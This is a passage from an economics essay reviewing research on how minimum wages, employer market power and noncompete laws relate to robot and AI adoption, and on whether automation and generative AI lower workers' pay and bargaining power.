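Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, studied what happened to routine jobs held by low-skilled workers, those with no more than a high school diploma, when US states raised their minimum wages between 1980 and 2015. They scored each occupation by how much of its work was routine, as opposed to unpredictable manual work or abstract thinking, and counted the most routine third of jobs as automatable. They estimated how the share of low-skilled workers in these jobs changed with the minimum wage, controlling for lasting differences between areas and national changes from year to year.

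A 10% rise in the minimum wage lowered the share of low-skilled jobs that were automatable by about 1%, from 30% to 29.7%. In manufacturing, the share fell by 1.8%, from 41% to about 40.3%. These changes were small but larger for some groups, including older workers in manufacturing. Lordan and Neumark also found that low-skilled people in automatable jobs were more likely to be out of work after a minimum wage increase, while opportunities for higher-skilled workers improved somewhat.

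Lordan and Neumark don't observe machines, so some of these routine jobs may have disappeared because firms closed, moved or cut back. Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan, whose work Lordan and Neumark describe, found losses between 1999 and 2009 in jobs with routine mental tasks but not routine manual ones. Lordan and Neumark report results separately by industry, age, sex and race, but not by employers' market power.

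### Minimum wages and robots

More recent studies observe the machines themselves, usually through customs records of imported robots. In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors link such records to US census data from 1992 to 2021. They estimate that a 10% higher minimum wage makes a manufacturer about 8% more likely to adopt robots. The 8% is relative to the average adoption rate, so if 10 in 1,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 11 do.

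The sample contains roughly 240,000 single-site firms, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The most convincing comparison, which gives an estimate of 8.4%, is between firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where the local economies are similar but the minimum wages differ. Firms that bought their robots from an American supplier would not appear as adopters in the import records, and the study does not measure what happened to the workers.

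Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, made a similar comparison between neighbouring Chinese cities in different provinces. They found that minimum wages had a negligible effect on robot imports from 2004 to 2007, but that from 2008 to 2012 a 10% increase in the minimum wage raised a firm's probability of adopting robots by 0.11 percentage points. The effect may have grown because robots had become good or cheap enough by 2008 for a moderate rise in wages to make them worth buying. In the example above, a higher minimum wage likewise does not lead to automation until it exceeds the price of a machine.

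Freeman, Liu and colleagues also found, in *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms’ Robot Adoption in China*, that minimum wages increased robot adoption, especially in large firms and in industries with a lot of routine work. They estimate that one robot does the work of about 15 people, yet firms that adopted robots ended up employing more workers, presumably because they expanded. In Turkey, where the government raised the minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, only medium and large firms responded clearly. Lichtenberg reports that after Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to adopt robots.

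Chu, Cozzi and Fan show in a theoretical model that a higher minimum wage increases automation if low-skilled and high-skilled workers are hard to substitute for each other and reduces it if they are easy to substitute.

Higher wages may also affect which machines people invent. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that expensive labour encourages labour-saving inventions. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and three co-authors tested this idea with patents for automation technology and found more of them where low-skilled wages rose. Rubens's July 2022 draft discusses a long-standing objection that labour is not really expensive if workers add as much value as they are paid. Rubens argues that the wage itself matters less than the gap between what workers add and what they earn, which patent counts alone can't show.

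Research on minimum wages does not yet cover generative AI, and the closest evidence is on IT spending in general. Dai and Qiu, in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, found that American workplaces budgeted between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year for IT in the first three years after a large increase in their state's minimum wage. Some of that money may have gone to tools that help workers without replacing any of them.

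### Why a union and a minimum wage can have opposite effects

Robot adoption rose with the minimum wage in most of these studies, while machine purchases seem to have fallen when Illinois miners won higher pay. One explanation is that a minimum wage stays the same however much a firm earns from its machines, whereas a union can ask for higher pay once the machines are profitable. Rubens cites earlier research in which unions discouraged innovation by taking part of the return. A union contract that fixed pay for many years might work more like a minimum wage and encourage automation if the agreed pay were high enough.

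Another explanation is that the strikes raised pay in isolated towns where employers had held it down, while many of the firms affected by minimum wages faced more competition for workers. This would match the table above, in which higher pay reduces automation only at the single employer. Researchers would have to compare powerful and weak employers after the same change in labour costs to tell the explanations apart.

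None of the results on minimum wages and automation described here compares employers with more and less market power. Freeman and colleagues' finding for large firms comes closest, but large firms can also spread the cost of installing robots over more output. The comparison is feasible, because Azar, Huetvaughn and colleagues made a similar comparison for jobs in American retail in *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration*. They used differences in employer concentration to explain why minimum wages often seem to eliminate few jobs, and found support for the monopsony explanation, that employers who had been underpaying workers could afford to pay more and keep them. The same method could show whether such employers also buy fewer machines.

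Such a study would still need a reliable measure of employer power. Faia, Lochner and Schoefer (2026), in *Monopsony, Markdowns, and Minimum Wages*, examined how the gap between pay and marginal revenue product changed at German firms after the 2015 minimum wage. The gap moved at most a quarter as much as the monopsony model predicts. They suggest four possible explanations: the gaps mostly reflect something other than employer power, researchers measure them badly, the minimum wage caused widespread labour shortages, or the standard model is incomplete. If much of the measured gap does not reflect employer power, sorting firms by that gap would not separate powerful employers from the rest.

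## Regional and country comparisons of robots and employer concentration

Regional studies use employer concentration as a rough proxy for employers' power and compare places with high and low concentration. Azar and colleagues find that robots were associated with larger job losses in concentrated American labour markets. Balmaceda finds that such markets were less likely to have companies that install robots. The first finding concerns the job losses that accompany robots and the second concerns whether companies install them, so the two do not necessarily conflict.

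### Job losses in concentrated labour markets

Azar and colleagues extend Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of the 722 commuting zones in the continental United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties where most residents also work. The data run from 1990 to 2015. Nobody has counted the robots in each zone over this period, so the researchers calculate each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. They start with the growth in robots per worker in 19 industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which adopted robots earlier than the US. They then subtract the growth that only kept pace with output and weight each industry by its share of the zone's jobs in 1970.

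Suppose European carmakers added 10 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. A zone with a fifth of its 1970 jobs in car making would have an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a zone without car plants would have none. Because the measure uses European trends and 1970 job shares, it does not change when a struggling local plant buys robots.

The researchers measure employer power by calculating the HHI of each industry in each zone in 1990 and averaging across industries. They keep the measure at its 1990 level so that later automation can't affect it. They calculate it from individual workplaces, so two factories with the same owner count as competitors.

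On average, one more robot per thousand workers lowered employment by about 2%. The effect on employment also depended on concentration:

effect on employment (%) = −1.240 − 12.855 × HHI

The table applies this formula, and the matching ones for other outcomes, to zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of concentration.

| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Average | HHI of 0.22 | HHI of 0.44 |
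|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | −2.3% | −4.1% | −6.9% |
| Manufacturing employment | −2.8% | −6.9% | −13.3% |
| Blue-collar employment | −4.6% | −7.4% | −11.8% |
| Hourly wages (1990–2007) | −2.6% | −3.3% | −4.4% |
| Unemployment rate | +0.6 points | +0.6 points | +0.8 points |
| Share of working-age people outside the labour force | +0.8 points | +1.9 points | +3.7 points |

Azar and colleagues' coefficients imply that the loss of total employment is 70% larger in the more concentrated zone, although they report about 60%. The coefficients do imply 60% for blue-collar jobs. The wage loss is 35% larger, as they report.

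The average loss is smaller than the loss at either percentile, probably because the regressions give more weight to zones with more people. The formula matches the average effect at an HHI of about 0.08, far below the 25th percentile, so the average mostly describes big cities. Most Americans therefore probably live where the estimated loss is closer to 2% than to 7%. The losses still tend to be larger in more concentrated zones when the zones are divided into four groups with equal populations.

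Unemployment rose by a similar amount everywhere. The additional job losses in concentrated zones appear as people who left the labour force, neither working nor looking for work. This makes sense if they had few other employers to apply to. Azar and colleagues cite research by Samuel Dodini and three co-authors, who found that people who lost their jobs in concentrated markets were more likely to stop looking for work and lost more of their earnings.

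### More robots, or more harm from each robot

Azar and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that powerful employers automated more when robots improved, as their model predicts in some cases. But they also acknowledge that they have no data on robot adoption by commuting zone. The job loss they measure is the product of two unknown numbers:

jobs lost per unit of exposure = robots installed per unit of exposure × jobs lost per robot

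A 70% larger loss could mean that firms in concentrated zones installed 70% more robots, or that they installed the same number and each robot eliminated 70% more jobs. The study's results are consistent with both explanations, so they are evidence of greater harm but not of faster adoption.

The greater harm might also have causes other than employer power. Concentrated labour markets are mostly in rural areas and small towns, and the Economic Policy Institute notes that most people work in markets with low or moderate concentration. When a factory in a small town lays people off, there may be few service jobs for them, and local shops may lose a large share of their customers. Both could happen even if the factory had paid its workers the full value of their work.

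The regressions control for population, education, age, industry and competition from Chinese imports. These controls allow small zones to grow more slowly than large ones, but the regressions let the effect of a robot vary only with concentration. If robots harm small zones more for some other reason, part of that difference will look like an effect of concentration. A simple check would be to let the effect of robots vary with population as well.

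### Fewer robot installers where employers are concentrated

Balmaceda uses the same 722 zones but looks for signs of the robots themselves. His outcome is whether a zone had any robot integrators in 2015, meaning companies that install, program and maintain industrial robots. He measures concentration from job advertisements posted between 2007 and 2021. Many advertisements don't name the employer, so he uses two versions of the HHI, one treating all unnamed employers as a single firm and the other treating each as a different firm.

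A one-standard-deviation rise in concentration is associated with a 7.5-percentage-point lower chance that a zone has an integrator in the first version, and a 5.1-point lower chance in the second. Both estimates are statistically significant and have the opposite sign from what Azar and colleagues predict for adoption.

Most of the raw difference, however, comes from other characteristics of the zones. The gap is more than 20 points in both versions when Balmaceda controls only for region and the ageing of the workforce, but it shrinks by roughly two thirds or more when he adds population, income, education and similar controls. In the first version, doubling a zone's population is associated with a 7-point higher chance of having an integrator, about the same increase as for a one-standard-deviation fall in concentration.

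Integrators are also an imperfect sign of local robot use. An integrator wants to be near many factories, so it may open in a city and send engineers to plants in surrounding towns, which would then have robots but no integrator. Timing is also a problem, because the advertisements continue for six years after Balmaceda observes the integrators, and robots may have changed who was hiring by then. He uses a statistical technique to isolate the effect of ageing but not the effect of concentration, and he presents the results only as motivation for his model.

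Azar and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. The quarter of zones most exposed to robots had an average HHI of 0.29 in 1990, compared with 0.38 in the least exposed quarter. Manufacturing provided 24% of jobs in the most exposed zones and 8% in the least exposed. Places with industries that use robots therefore tended to have more competition for workers already, regardless of their employers' later decisions about automation.

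### Robot imports across countries

Balmaceda also compares about 100 countries. He estimates markdowns in manufacturing from World Bank surveys of firms, and measures robot adoption by the value of robots each country imported between 1996 and 2015, minus those it re-exported, per thousand industrial workers. In the average country, workers received about 63% of marginal revenue product. A country one standard deviation further from competition, where workers received about 47%, imported 44% fewer robots by his calculation. (He appears to read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage, and the exact figure would be about 35%.)

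This estimate controls for region and ageing but not income. Poor countries buy few robots because wages are low and capital is scarce, and they also often have weak competition for workers. When Balmaceda adds income per person, population and schooling, the estimated relationship shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically significant. The new estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect in either direction.

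The relationship is clearest among middle-income countries and close to zero among the richest and the poorest. In a separate chart of 20 countries with many robots, Balmaceda leaves out South Korea as an extreme outlier. Korea had 101 robots per thousand manufacturing employees, and its workers received about 56% of their marginal revenue product, less than the average in his larger sample.

Korea's large markdown may partly reflect its robots, since automation can make firms seem to underpay their workers more than they do. Balmaceda's estimates are open to this error because he assumes that all firms in an industry use the same production technology wherever they are. The error can't explain why he finds fewer robots where markdowns are larger, because it would make markdowns look larger where there are more robots. But it is another reason not to conclude much from differences between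 countries.

### Why both regional results can be true

A town can install fewer robots than a city and still lose more jobs on balance. Suppose each has a thousand workers in the industries that use robots. Firms in the city install two robots, which replace ten people, seven of whom find other work nearby. The town's only large employer installs one robot, which replaces five people, one of whom finds other work. Employment falls by four in the town and three in the city.

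In this example, Azar and colleagues' measured result and Balmaceda's are both correct. But employer power cannot have both increased and reduced automation for the same firms and machines. The regional data don't show which effect occurred, because one study has no data on robots and the other can't separate employer power from the many other differences between cities and small towns.

### Firms whose owners also own their rivals

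Research on common ownership, where the same large investors, such as BlackRock or Vanguard, hold shares in several companies, comes closer to testing the effect on individual firms. If those companies hire from the same pool of workers, their owners gain little from having them outbid one another. Azar, Qiu and Sojourner (2021), in *Common Ownership Reduces Wages and Employment*, found that pay and employment fell in markets more affected by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors.

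*From Shares to Machines* (Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues, 2026) adds common ownership to the task model. In the earlier example, one more worker cost a firm $30 an hour, including $10 in raises for the 100 people it already employed. Suppose a rival in the same town also has 100 workers and must match these raises, which adds $10 an hour to its costs. The firm would normally ignore the rival's added cost. But if shared owners lead the firm to give the rival's profits half the weight of its own, it will act as if the new worker cost $35. It would then use a $32 machine it would otherwise have rejected. If the rival were in another region, its wages would not change, so common ownership would make no difference.

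To test this, the researchers use 53 mergers between institutional investors from 1990 to 2010. When an investor with shares in one firm merges with an investor in another, the two firms gain a common owner, for reasons that probably have little to do with either firm's plans for automation. The sample contains 1,923 American public companies with patents. An algorithm uses the text of each patent to classify it as automation or not. It correctly identifies about 77% of automation patents in a test sample. The patents it classifies as automation include an automatic taco machine and a hair dye applicator, though the applicator is a less plausible example.

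In the April 2026 version, a merger that created common ownership among local rivals raised a firm's yearly chance of producing an automation patent by 22.7 percentage points, from a base of 43%. In a June revision, Emmens and colleagues reduced this estimate to 3.79 points, about 9% of the base, and reduced the estimated fall in yearly employment growth from about 23 percentage points to 3.8. The new estimates are almost exactly one sixth of the old ones, presumably because the old ones added up six years of effects. The revised estimates are much easier to believe, since the April version implied that the average firm went from growing by 15% a year to shrinking by 9%.

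The additional patents mostly covered production methods, not automated products for consumers, and the researchers found no similar rise in patents unrelated to automation. According to Emmens and colleagues, both effects disappear when the firms don't share a labour market. This comparison is fairly convincing for patents but weaker for employment, because in the April version the estimated fall in employment was about as large among firms that didn't share a labour market, though not statistically significant.

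The study supports Azar and colleagues' mechanism better than any of the regional evidence does. In Balmaceda's model, less competition for workers would have made workers more profitable to keep and so reduced automation. However, the study measures invention, not adoption. A company may patent a machine it never uses, and most firms that automate buy equipment somebody else invented. The sample also includes only public companies that patent, which had 5,600 employees on average.

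### Laws that make it harder to leave

Employers also gain power when the law stops workers from moving to a competitor. Many American workers sign noncompete agreements, which bar them from joining or starting a rival firm, usually for a year or two. States differ in how strictly they enforce these agreements, and some have changed their rules. Chen, Balasubramanian and Forman (2024), in *How does worker mobility affect business adoption of a new technology?*, used these changes to study machine learning adoption at more than 153,000 American workplaces from 2010 to 2018.

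Workplaces adopted less machine learning when workers became freer to leave. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues estimate that adoption fell by 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average adoption rate of 9.7% in 2018. It fell by 0.9 points at workplaces with more than 100 employees and did not clearly change at smaller ones. Adoption of touchscreen tablets, which require less training and adaptation, did not change significantly.

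This is direct evidence that a form of employer power can increase AI adoption, but probably not because AI lets firms avoid raising wages. The software was business analytics with machine learning built in, which might help a manager work out why sales had fallen in one region. Staff need training to use it well, and a rival can then hire them away. A firm that can keep its trained staff has more reason to invest, much as in hold-up theory. The study doesn't show that the software replaced anyone.

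Another legal doctrine, inevitable disclosure, lets a company block a former employee from working for a competitor if the new job would supposedly force her to reveal trade secrets. Twenty-one states had adopted it at some point by 2011. ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets* reports that Bharadwaj Kannan and his colleagues found that firms' capital investment rose by 3.5% after adoption and capital per worker by 5.5%. Research spending did not rise significantly.

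Their explanation also differs from Azar and colleagues'. In their account, young workers expect trouble leaving later and demand higher starting pay, which makes recruits expensive and machines more attractive. The capital in this study includes all kinds of equipment, so we can't tell how much of it was used for automation.

All three firm-level studies find more investment or automation-related invention where employers have more power. None compares individual firms' η with their purchases of machines that replace workers.

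### Data that would answer the adoption question

A convincing study would need to track machine purchases at each workplace over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for imported robots in their minimum-wage study by linking import records to census data. Researchers would also need data on robots bought from American suppliers and, for AI, on which tasks the software took over and which it only helped with.

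They would also need an estimate of η from before the purchase, for the jobs the machine could do and not just for the whole firm. Records that follow workers between employers, like those Webber used, could provide such estimates for groups of similar workplaces, but rarely for a single small firm.

Even with both kinds of data, firms with a low η may differ from other firms in size, location and products. The best test would use an event that changed η but not the price of machines or the demand for the firm's products. A ban on noncompete agreements might work if the study covered only jobs that require little training, so that firms' fear of losing trained staff did not affect the result. A fall in robot purchases at the affected firms, compared with similar firms elsewhere, would support Azar and colleagues, while a rise would support Balmaceda, especially if it were in machines that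 replace everyone in a job at once.

The sample would have to be large because few firms buy robots. Suppose 1% of firms with little power over wages adopt them during the study, and 1.2% of firms with a lot of power do. Even in a simple randomised comparison, researchers would need about 43,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The roughly 240,000 manufacturers in the minimum-wage study would be enough, but perhaps not for separate results by industry or type of machine.

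To measure harm as well, the researchers would have to follow both the people who left and those who stayed. They could then calculate the jobs and pay lost per machine, which Azar and colleagues could not do. They could also check whether pay grew more slowly for the remaining workers in the same job, as Azar and colleagues' model predicts.

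## Whether automation and AI increase employers' power over wages

Automation could increase employers' power over wages even if that power did not affect which machines they bought. A fall in pay after a new technology arrives does not prove that this has happened. Suppose a worker adds $30 an hour and earns $20, as the wage rule predicts for an η of 2. If software takes over part of her job and she then adds only $24, her pay falls to $16. That is still 67% of what she adds, so her employer has no more power over her than before. If instead she still adds $30 but most other firms that might have hired her stop recruiting, η might fall to about 1.1. Her pay would also fall to $16, but that would be only 53% of what she adds. Researchers have to estimate the markdown or η as well as the wage to tell these cases apart.

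### How technology can lower pay without replacing anyone

A machine can weaken a worker's bargaining position even if her employer never buys it. Suppose the worker who adds $30 an hour could earn $15 elsewhere, and she and the firm split the gain from working together equally. If the firm would earn nothing from her job without her, the gain is $15 and her pay is $22.50. If a machine that could do the job for $24 an hour then comes on the market, the firm could make $6 an hour with it. The gain from employing her instead is now only $9, and her pay drops to $19.50. The firm doesn't buy the machine because she still costs less.

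Leduc and Liu built a model in which the threat of automation weakens workers in this way. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson note in *The Commoditization of Labor* (2026) that the threat in that model holds workers back during booms. Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, suggested in October 2026 that AI's potential to replace some workers could weaken their bargaining power and slow wage growth. He also said that AI had not yet changed labour market trends, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026).

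The threat of automation affects wages only if workers bargain over pay. An employer that sets wages by the wage rule ignores machines it does not intend to buy. In the earlier local-market example, a machine that cost more than $26.67 did not affect wages.

Technology can also make workers easier to replace with other workers. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson call this commoditization. In their model, people still do every task, but the firm standardises some tasks so that the result no longer depends on who does them. They give the example of an espresso machine, which makes much the same coffee whoever presses the button. The output of a job is

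output = z^s × q^(1 − s)

where z is the quality of the firm's technology, q is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks the firm has standardised. Suppose z is 4, and the firm can hire an expert with a q of 4 or a beginner with a q of 1. With no standardisation, the beginner produces 75% less than the expert. If the firm standardises half the tasks, she produces 50% less, and if it standardises 90% of them, only 13% less. The firm can then afford to be less choosy and fills its vacancies faster.

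A firm that can easily fill a job loses less when a worker turns down its offer. In the model, this changes the wage rule to

w = η/(1 + η) × (marginal revenue product − value of the unfilled job)

An unfilled job has value because the firm has already paid for the shop or the equipment and expects to find someone to work there. Suppose η is 2 and a worker adds $30 an hour. If the unfilled job is worth $6 an hour to the firm, she earns $16 instead of $20, so her pay falls to 53% of what she adds even though η is the same. The result depends on jobs being costly to create. When Fukui and colleagues let unfilled jobs lose their value, standardisation raises workers' share of what these firms produce.

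Finally, technology can reduce the number of other employers who want to hire a worker. If firms advertise fewer jobs for copywriters, a copywriter who dislikes her pay has fewer other jobs to apply for, so a pay cut is less likely to make her leave, which lowers η. The other two mechanisms improve the firm's alternatives and can lower pay without reducing η, so a study that estimates only η could miss them.

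### Evidence for commoditization

Fukui and colleagues test their model against the history of American firms with at least 10,000 employees, whose share of employment rose by 4.3 percentage points between 1980 and 2023. They calculate how far the cost of standardisation must have fallen to produce that growth. In the simulation, these firms increase the standardised share of tasks from 50% to about 63%. Their output per worker rises by more than 25% and their wages fall by about 8%, so wages fall by roughly a quarter relative to output per worker.

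The simulation also reproduces much of the decline in the pay gap between large and small firms, which it was not designed to match. In the 1980s, the largest firms paid almost 60% more than the smallest, but by the 2010s they paid only about 20% more. In the model, the gap falls from just over 50% to about 30%. If large firms in the model had grown only because they became more productive, the gap would have widened, since they would have had to raise pay to attract more workers.

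Evidence on hiring costs is weaker. In surveys by an American association of personnel managers, firms with more than 5,000 employees spent about a third as much on each hire as firms with fewer than 100. The model predicts this if large firms are less choosy, but they may also spend less because more of their jobs are easy to fill. The surveys also do not cover a representative sample of firms.

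None of this evidence concerns generative AI, but the same could happen if a chatbot helped new customer-service agents perform nearly as well as experienced ones. Fukui and colleagues mention agents who read scripted answers from a computer and need to know little about the product. They also quote an account of warehouses where spoken instructions through a headset cut training from two or three weeks to two or three days.

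### Robots and German factory workers

The most direct evidence that automation affects the markdown comes from Germany. Byambasuren uses the production-function method to estimate markdowns at manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2018. Workers at the median plant received 89 cents of each euro they added, compared with the average of 79 cents mentioned earlier. He then looks at how markdowns changed in areas whose industries were more exposed to robots. For this he uses the spread of robots in other European countries, as the American regional study did.

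Robot exposure increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. The exposure measure covers a whole area, so it includes plants that had no robots but whose workers might have feared them. Byambasuren attributes the result to the threat of automation. In his model, unions negotiate wages and the firm then decides how many people to employ. The threat affects routine and other workers differently if separate unions bargain for them, presumably because the routine workers' union can't count on the support of colleagues who are harder to replace.

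Automation can look like employer power when measured with the production-function method. This error would probably affect estimates for routine workers most, because robots do their kind of work. But the error doesn't easily explain why the effect depends on the strength of unions, so the threat of automation is a more plausible explanation.

The effect was too small to determine the national trend. Across German manufacturing, workers' share of marginal revenue product rose between 1997 and 2018, most clearly after the financial crisis, while Germany was one of the world's leading users of robots. Routine workers also received a larger share than workers in other jobs. Robots may still have kept their share from rising further in some places.

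Findings on computers and software are mixed. Byambasuren reports that Kirov and Traina found larger wage markdowns at American manufacturing plants that invested more in information technology, while Mengano found that information technology played only a minor role in French workers' bargaining power. Both results are correlations, and plants that buy more software may differ in other ways.

### Pay in American offices after ChatGPT

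Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, study American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They measure each occupation's AI exposure as the share of its tasks that a language model could do or speed up. They compare how pay changed in more and less exposed jobs after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

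They use official wage statistics up to 2025 and records from Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job advertisements, up to June 2026. The table compares jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure with jobs at the 10th.

| Outcome | Difference after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, official data, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Share of workers moving to another job each year | −2.8 percentage points |
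| Share of workers leaving without soon finding another job | No clear change |
| Employment | No clear change |

These changes are relative to pay in the less exposed jobs. If pay rose by 10% in those jobs, the first row would mean it rose by about 4.6% in the more exposed ones. Starting pay probably fell most because a firm can lower its next offer more easily than it can cut the pay of current staff. Revelio estimates starting pay partly from other sources, but advertised pay, which comes directly from job advertisements, fell by a similar amount.

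Remote work could have produced the same pattern, because many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home. The researchers therefore measure how many advertisements in each occupation offered remote work before ChatGPT, and allow pay to change differently over time depending on that number. Rising interest rates could also explain the pattern, since they may have hurt technology companies more than other employers. The researchers therefore compare jobs in the same industry and year in the official data, and jobs in the same firm and year in the Revelio data. They also still find a fall in starting pay after accounting for separate shocks to each occupation within each firm and each city.

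The size of the fall in the official data is less certain. The researchers give more weight to some jobs so that the more and less exposed ones otherwise resemble each other. With these weights, the comparison gives an average fall in pay of 4.6% over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, but only about 1.3% without them.

Some jobs may have disappeared even though there is no clear effect on employment. The central estimate is a fall of about 11%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 28% to a rise of 10%. The data are much too noisy to show that firms cut pay instead of jobs.

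By 2026, starting pay had fallen by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. Among junior staff, the largest estimated fall was for people over 40. The effect on pay was about twice as large at firms with more than 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50.

### Why a European Central Bank study found no effect on pay

Moder and Pommer (2026) reached almost the opposite result in *AI and the US labour market*, an analysis for the European Central Bank. They found no significant effect of AI on pay, but jobs at high risk of replacement grew by about 15 percentage points less than jobs at low risk between 2019 and 2025.

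| | Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín | Moder and Pommer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs covered | Office-based industries | Whole economy |
| Measure of AI | Share of tasks a language model could do or speed up | Risk that AI replaces the worker, in three levels |
| Starting point | 2022 | 2019 |
| Pay | Median, advertised and starting pay | Median pay |
| Separate control for remote work | Yes | No |

Moder and Pommer use a measure of risk that depends partly on whether AI is likely to help a worker or replace her. A computer science teacher has the same exposure to AI as a programmer but a lower risk. The low-risk group includes electricians and high-school teachers, and the high-risk group includes economists and graphic designers. Pay in these jobs can change for many reasons unrelated to AI. Moder and Pommer control for differences between industries, but because of its starting point, their comparison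 also includes the upheaval of the pandemic.

The results on pay conflict less than they seem to. Moder and Pommer study the median pay of everyone in an occupation, which changes slowly. If the true effect on this measure is close to the 1.3% that Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín find in their unweighted estimate, a broader comparison could easily miss it. Moder and Pommer's result casts doubt on a sharp fall in pay for everyone in exposed jobs, but it doesn't contradict the fall in pay for new staff, which they did not measure.

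The employment results are also compatible, since the other study's margin of error includes a fall of 15%. However, part of the gap Moder and Pommer found had opened before ChatGPT's release, when firms were already using other kinds of AI and the pandemic was changing which workers they needed.

### Whether employers gained power or needed the work less

To find out whether employers gained power, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate how strongly pay affected workers' decisions to leave. A firm may raise pay when it expects people to quit, so simply comparing pay with departures could mislead. Like Bassier and colleagues, they therefore use only the part of pay that comes from the firm, which they estimate from occupations other than the worker's own.

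Before ChatGPT, 10% higher advertised pay reduced the yearly chance of leaving a job with average exposure by about 1.8 percentage points. Afterwards, the reduction was only about 0.9 points. The researchers double the separation elasticity to get η. The table gives their estimates for five levels of exposure and expresses pay as a share of marginal revenue product.

| AI exposure | η before | η after | Implied share before | Implied share after |
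|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 3.7 | 2.7 | 79% | 73% |
| Second fifth | 4.0 | 2.6 | 80% | 72% |
| Middle fifth | 4.6 | 2.9 | 82% | 74% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.3 | 3.2 | 84% | 76% |
| Highest fifth | 10.3 | 5.9 | 91% | 85% |

η fell by 43% in the most exposed jobs and by 28% in the least exposed, which suggests that AI made workers less responsive to pay. But the most exposed workers started with the most freedom to leave, and employers still had less power over them after ChatGPT than they had over the least exposed workers before it.

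If workers' contributions had stayed the same, the fall in η would have lowered pay by about 6% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and about 7% in the least exposed fifth. So under the wage rule, greater employer power can't explain why pay fell more in the most exposed jobs. A more likely reason is that firms became willing to pay less for the exposed tasks, as in the first example in this section, where the worker's contribution fell from $30 to $24.

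A change that affected all five groups may have had little to do with AI. The years before ChatGPT include the very tight labour market after the pandemic, and η would probably have fallen in every kind of job as hiring slowed.

Doubling the separation elasticity may also exaggerate the fall in η, because recruitment may have changed less than departures. When jobs are scarce, workers may be afraid to leave, but a firm with a vacancy may have plenty of applicants and no need to raise wages to hire one. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín treat the markdowns as an illustration and accept that employers need not have gained power for any reason other than lower demand for exposed work. Lower demand could make other offers scarcer, and so make workers less likely to leave over pay.

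The fall in job changes fits this explanation better than commoditization. Before ChatGPT, about 10 in 100 workers moved directly to another job each year, and the estimated effect would reduce that to about 7. In Fukui and colleagues' model, workers in standardised jobs earn less but find new jobs more easily. Exposed workers instead seem to have had fewer good offers, or offers that compared badly with their current pay because starting wages had fallen.

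### Monitoring and personalised pay

Software can also change how employers manage the workers they keep. The Economic Policy Institute argues that employers can use AI to control wages and how hard people work, but that the underlying problem is workers' lack of power. It blames the decline of unions, the falling value of the federal minimum wage and changes in economic policy more than technology. This is a reasonable account of recent decades, but AI could still increase employers' power.

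The effort model gives one way this could happen. In the earlier example, the firm caught one in four of those who slacked off and had to pay a worker $4 an hour more than her alternative. If monitoring software catches half of them, the firm needs to pay only $2 more, so it can cut her pay by $2 even though η has not changed and no machine has taken over any of her work. The firm also has less reason to replace her, because the job now pays a smaller rent.

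An employer might also use software to predict the lowest wage each applicant would accept. In the extreme case described earlier, a firm that knew these wages exactly paid each worker no more than that and bought no machines. Personalised pay could therefore give employers more of the gains from work while weakening one of their reasons to automate.

### How AI could give workers more options

The same technology could make it easier to leave a bad employer. A worker who learns to use a general AI tool can take that skill to a competitor, where knowledge of a system that only her current firm uses would be no help. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín find that people who list generative AI skills on their profiles have starting pay about 8 to 9% higher than similar colleagues. These people may be more capable in other ways, so the skills themselves may account for only part of the difference. Starting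 pay was lower in jobs where such skills were more common, which suggests the advantage may shrink as more people acquire them.

AI might also help people find vacancies and write applications, which should raise η. A comparison of more and less exposed occupations would miss this effect if workers in all occupations benefited equally. But the estimated η fell at every level of exposure, so any such benefit was too small to offset whatever else was lowering η.

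Self-employment is less convincing for people in occupations exposed to AI as a way to escape employers' power over wages. AI can help one person do the work of a small team, but it can also let her customers do that work themselves. Moder and Pommer cite research on a large online hiring platform, which found that employment and earnings fell for freelancers in highly affected occupations after generative AI tools appeared.

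Commoditization can also help workers if it is widespread. A fast-food chain that standardises its jobs can replace a cook more easily, but if other chains do the same, the cook can also find another job more easily. In the model of Fukui and colleagues, workers' share of output stays the same if all firms are identical and all of them standardise. The share falls when the most productive firms standardise more than the others, and the model predicts that these firms gain the most from doing so.

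People may also respond to the threat of automation in ways that strengthen their bargaining position. Byambasuren mentions research in which American workers who feared losing their jobs to automation were more likely to want to join a union. He also describes a study of drivers of horse-drawn wagons in the early 1900s, when motor trucks were about to replace them. Young people avoided the trade, and employers had to pay more to those who still entered it. If students now avoid occupations they expect AI to take over, firms that still need people in those jobs may have to pay more.

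### Whether power and automation reinforce each other

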